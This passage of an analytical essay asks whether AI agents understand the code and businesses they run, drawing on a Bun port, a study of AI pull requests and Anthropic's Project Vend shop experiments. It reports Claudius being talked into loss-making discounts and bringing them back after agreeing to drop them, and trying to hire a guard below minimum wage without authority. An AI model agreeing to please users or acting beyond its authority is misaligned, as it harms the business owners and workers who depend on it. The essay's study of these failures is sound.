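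The port also introduced 19 known regressions, meaning faults in things that had worked before. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Zig's `assert` always evaluates the expression inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version that users run, along with any work inside it. In one place, this meant that Bun never added a file to a record it needed later. This resembles the failure to distinguish a copy of a list from a second name for it. But 19 is a small number for a program of this size, even if users find more, and a human translator could easily make the same mistake.

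### A company with 802 developers

Most maintenance has no finished original to copy. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The chief measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the company has accepted. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

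The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when about 90% carried a label attributing them to AI. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and used colleagues' output in the same months to account for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is that AI use had raised output by about 46% by the end of the period. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though He et al. think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

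The gain was larger in newer code. In repositories (collections of code) created since 2022, starting to use AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, which He and colleagues couldn't reliably distinguish from zero. This is roughly what Naur's view would predict, since the reasons behind old code are more likely to be in the heads of people who wrote it years ago. However, the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which could explain the difference without Naur's view.

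It is harder to tell whether the changes were good. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show how easy the code will be to maintain. Naur's compiler took about ten years to lose its structure. The ten-years-first version of `final_price` would also look fine by these measures until the shop raised the senior discount.

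People also reviewed less of the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers learn how a program works partly by reviewing its code, so fewer people may now have the theory of it. If no one has the theory, Naur would call the program dead even if it still runs. As long as some developers have it and use it to choose tasks and reject bad changes, the company's output doesn't show what the models could maintain alone.

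### A shop in an office

A programmer can leave decisions about discounts to the shop's owner. In a 2025 experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, gave those decisions to Claude Sonnet 3.7. The model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, made up of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Nicknamed Claudius, it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through Slack, a workplace messaging service. It could search the web, and it could also keep notes, since the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Andon Labs staff restocked the shelves.

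The shop lost money. Customers talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes, and it let many others use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, and sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It also offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they were nearly all of its customers.

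Suppose an item costs the shop 3.20 and has a list price of 4.00. With 25% off, an employee pays 3.00, so the shop loses 0.20 on almost every sale. A discount for nearly everyone can work, since a shop could raise the list price to 5.33 and receive 4.00 from each employee. But the manager would then have to treat the discounted price as the usual one when working out whether the shop makes money.

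An employee pointed out to Claudius that "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called this an excellent point. After further discussion, it announced that it would get rid of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Claudius's reply to the employee who criticised the discount suggests it could follow the objection once someone raised it. The models that recommended walking to the car wash also seemed to have relevant knowledge they didn't use. But there are other possible explanations. Claudius may have lost track of its decision, since Anthropic says learning and memory were substantial problems. Anthropic also suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That would fit Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion of a stable aim of pleasing the user, but it would also explain why Claudius agreed with the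 employee, whether or not it understood the criticism.

On an ability-based account, these explanations matter less to whether a model understands how to run a shop at a profit. Someone who keeps returning to a policy that loses money doesn't have that ability, whatever the reason. But the explanations matter a great deal to whether the model understands what a discount is, because a forgetful shopkeeper can still know that.

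### The second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a report on the second phase, describes a more successful business with far fewer weeks at a loss. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, ran the shop. They could always see what the shop had paid for each item, had better tools for research and for keeping track of customers, and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes.

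Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive and make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which brought in no revenue, and it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A full refund costs the shop five times as much as a 20% discount on the same sale. Anyone who counted only discounts would have concluded that the agents had learned to protect the shop's income. Anthropic thinks the business may have become profitable despite Cash.

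The agents still missed facts that a shopkeeper might need. They were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Many human managers wouldn't have known that either. Claudius made a more telling mistake after an employee reported shoplifting. It tried to hire him as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone.

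It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from better models. The models, tools, instructions and procedures all changed, some more than once. The customers, who were Anthropic's employees, had also begun to tire of pressing for discounts. If a manager sells fewer items at a loss once it can always see what each one cost, the earlier manager may only have lacked information.

### Shops and a café in 2026

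In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a physical shop in San Francisco, and put an agent called Luna in charge. The company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Ryan, in the trade publication RetailWire, identifies the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna decides what to sell and what to charge.

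An early Ukrainian-language article, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, put the shop's losses at about $13,000. It also gave Luna's estimate that the shop needed to take in about $500 a day to break even, about half of it to cover rent. In September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) still described the shop as losing money fast. Many new shops run by people also lose money, so the losses aren't strong evidence against Luna's grasp of business. The founders wrote in a blog post, quoted by Observer, that they weren't trying to build a chain of shops, but Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs.

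In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten a policy it had written itself and needed a reminder. This is the same problem Goedecke describes, in a different job. It is uncertain how far the dismissal was Luna's own decision, because Andon Labs formally employs the staff and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone (Fortune, 2026).

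Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm, with an agent called Mona as its manager. Willison (2026), quoting the company, reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, Mona ordered 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. Missing information might explain the eggs, if nobody had told Mona that there was no stove. The canned tomatoes are harder to excuse, because Mona must have known they were for fresh sandwiches, and they are obviously unsuitable for that.

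### Separating the model from its tools

Trials like these reveal things that short tests can't. The discount codes took days to return, and a benchmark with one question about employee discounts would have shown only that Claudius gave a sensible answer. Customers also behave in ways that no test designer would think of, and a bad decision costs someone money. But events in a real shop can't be rerun, so Anthropic can't find out what would have happened if Claudius had read its notes before the codes returned.

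In principle, a simulation can help show why the agent kept offering the employee discount. Andon Labs had already created Vending-Bench, in which models run a simulated vending machine business that researchers can restart as often as they like. They could run the same week many times and change one thing at a time: whether the agent sees what each item cost, whether it is reminded of its decision to drop the discount, and whether customers plead for an exception. If the reminder alone stopped the discounts, the cause was probably memory. If the agent kept offering them despite seeing the costs and the reminder, but stopped when customers no longer asked, its eagerness to please would be a better explanation. However, Anthropic warns that simulations have limits, and simulated customers may be less inventive than its employees.

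A comparison with humans would also help. Anthropic judged that Claudius did worse than it would expect of a human manager, but it didn't test a person under the same conditions. Researchers could ask someone to manage a café entirely by text message, without visiting it, relying on written notes from previous days. That person might well order the eggs, but it would be more surprising if they ordered canned tomatoes for the sandwiches or brought back a discount within a week of agreeing to abolish it.
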